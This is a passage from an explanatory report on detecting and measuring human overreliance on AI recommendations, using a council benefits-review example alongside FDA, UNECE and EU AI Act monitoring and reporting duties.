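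Questions B and D could leave overreliance undetected in AI that advises people. Software that draws a box around a suspected fracture has a very simple interface, and by 2026 boxes on X-rays have a long history, so a maker could argue under question D that it needn't send test data. But in the experiments on mammograms and X-rays, people relied too much on outputs as simple as a box or a number. Henry and Forton read the AI draft as calling for tests of how users interpret outputs even where the physical interaction is simple, so the two documents seem to differ here.

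Question B has a similar gap. The maker could retrain its fracture model without changing the screen. If the retrained model makes fewer errors, but of a different kind, users may catch a smaller share of them. Unless the FDA treats the model's outputs as part of the interface, the maker could answer "no" and send only a short summary.

According to Lenz, FDA reviewers expect to see the results of user studies, and makers should be ready to share them even if they conclude that the guidance doesn't call for it. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, adds that a maker that gives a rationale instead of running a new test should include objective evidence that its safeguards still work. The FDA generally did not expect the new information in submissions it received before 1 August 2026.

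The position on chatbots and similar devices is less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Signals after release

A test before release covers the first days of use at best. Users' behaviour can change over the following years, as it did among the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, and a supplier would learn of this only by continuing to measure it.

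#### Override rates

The share of outputs that users reject is the easiest figure to collect because the software can log it. Suppose the council's software makes recommendations on 10,000 applications, reviewers override 50 of them, and later checks establish that 200 of the software's recommendations were wrong. Even if every override corrected an error, 150 errors got through. If only 30 did, 170 errors got through and reviewers also overrode 20 correct recommendations.

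In general:

errors that passed ≥ wrong outputs − overrides

If reviewers override fewer outputs than the software gets wrong, some errors must have got through. An override rate above the error rate doesn't show that they caught the errors, since they could have overridden only correct outputs. A falling override rate could mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking.

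The council can interpret the figure only if it knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose an assessor rechecks a random 500 of the 10,000 cases, without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision, and finds that the software was wrong in ten. The error rate is then probably between 1 and 4 percent, or roughly 100 to 400 errors. Reviewers made only 50 overrides, so even if there were only 100 errors, about half or more got through. At eight minutes per case, the recheck takes about 67 hours, which is a modest amount of work for this information.

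#### Review times

Time stamps are useful mainly for identifying approvals that were too fast to have involved a check. Nobody can compare payslips with a recommendation in ten seconds, but a reviewer who took ten minutes may have spent them on something else. The council should therefore count the approvals that took less than the minimum time a careful reviewer would need, because a few very long cases can hide them in an average.

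It can also check whether reviewers spend longer on applications with five payslips than on those with one. If the times are the same, reviewers are probably not reading the payslips. Both figures stop being useful if managers make them targets, because staff will learn to leave cases open longer before they click.

#### Planted test cases

Airport security has long tested screeners while they work. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. The method works because the test ends before it can affect a passenger.

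The council could do the same with applications from households that don't exist, as long as its system withdraws each one before it sends a letter or a payment. AESIA restricts planted errors to test environments, but the case for doing so is weaker here because an invented household carries less risk than a false recommendation about a real one.

One planted case a week for each of the council's four reviewers gives only about 17 a month. If reviewers accepted 30 percent of them, the margin of error for that month would be more than 20 points, so the council could notice a collapse in checking but not a gradual decline. After a year, with about 200 cases, the margin for those four reviewers would be about 6 points. The council should tell staff that it plants cases, and use the results to improve the product and the workload before using them to judge individuals. Otherwise reviewers will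 put their effort into spotting the planted cases.

#### Periods without the system

The council can also have people occasionally work without the recommendation. This shows whether they are losing the skill to check it and provides independent answers to compare with the software's.

Hiding the recommendation in a random one in 20 cases is better than switching the software off for a week, because that week may differ from others in workload or the kind of applications. Differences between periods also weakened the Polish colonoscopy study. If the software reveals its recommendation after the reviewer has answered, the applicant loses nothing, and each case yields data for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. At 180 checked cases a day, one in 20 gives nine a day, or about 190 a month. The software will be right in most of these, so the council will learn about underreliance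 sooner than overreliance.

### Duties to monitor and report

#### Cars

Section 7 of the original version of UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to run a monitoring programme that collects evidence of how safely their driver assistance systems perform on the road. A carmaker must notify the approval authority as soon as practical when it learns of a serious crash in which the system was on, or had been on within the previous five seconds. A crash counts as serious if somebody needed medical help or an airbag or similar device went off. The carmaker must then investigate whether the system was involved and report any remedy it plans.

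At least once a year, it must also report:

- the serious crashes it knows of;
- the number of vehicles with the system, and the distance they drove with it active and on standby;
- how often the car responded to an unresponsive driver, for instance with a safe stop;
- how often the system switched itself off, and whether the cause was a fault, a situation beyond its limits or something else;
- the share of distance driven with the driver's chosen speed above the limit that the system had determined.

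The distance driven makes it possible to calculate a rate, which American regulators can't do with the crash reports they receive. The number of safe stops per million kilometres is also a usable signal of overreliance, because the car makes a safe stop only after the driver has ignored a series of warnings.

UNECE defines a "driver override" but does not ask carmakers to count overrides or the earlier warnings that drivers responded to. The yearly report would not have included the two swerves that the Mountain View driver corrected before his fatal crash, because neither caused a collision. An authority can agree with a carmaker on additional information, so it could ask for data on overrides followed by hard steering or braking. Authorities are also starting to share what they learn. UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), which the UN forum has adopted,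 gives guidance on exchanging incident information through a common database.

#### High-risk AI in the EU

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check whether it still complies with the Act's requirements. The article does not mention automation bias. But human oversight under Article 14 is one of those requirements, so there is a good argument that a provider must check whether people can still oversee the system effectively, which monitoring the model's accuracy alone would not show.

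The deployer, here the council, holds most of the necessary data, including overrides, time stamps and complaints, but Article 72 provides only that deployers may supply data. The council and its supplier would benefit from agreeing in the contract what the council will share and in what form. The article also exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities, so the provider of a face-recognition system may never learn how often detectives accepted a wrong match.

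Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within ten if somebody has died. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An incident counts even if the system caused it only indirectly. Overreliance usually causes harm this way, because a person makes the final decision. But the authorities will never hear of a wrong refusal that a reviewer caught or that nobody noticed, so these reports will be no better than crash counts at showing how often people follow wrong outputs.

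### What tests miss

People tend to be more careful when they know somebody is watching, so an overreliance rate of 30 percent in a test is more likely to be too low than too high.

Suppliers raise the share of errors in these tests because testing at realistic error rates would take too many hours. The software is wrong 5 percent of the time, so a reviewer would have to work through 200 applications to see ten errors. At eight minutes each, that takes about 27 hours, or more than 530 hours for all 20 reviewers. With a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time, each reviewer would need more than three weeks of full-time work.

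Raising the error rate for a test probably changes the share of errors that reviewers catch. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found such an effect in people who searched cluttered images without any AI. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did. If reviewers respond to AI errors in a similar way, a test in which a quarter of the outputs are wrong will overstate how well they catch errors in normal use, where errors are rarer. A supplier can roughly estimate the difference by giving one group errors in 25 percent of cases and another group errors in 5 percent. The second group will produce few data points per person, but a large difference would still be visible.

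Planted errors can also be too obvious. People tend to invent errors that look wrong, such as an income of zero for a family with two payslips. Using errors from the software's own history only partly solves this, because the known errors are mostly ones that somebody caught. A blind recheck of random cases is the best way to find the errors that people miss, which is another reason to do the 500-case audit before planning the next test.

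The council can use the time stamps to check how far to trust the result. If the reviewers took seven minutes per case in the test but take three on the job, the test measured what they can do when they try, and the council should expect them to catch fewer errors there.
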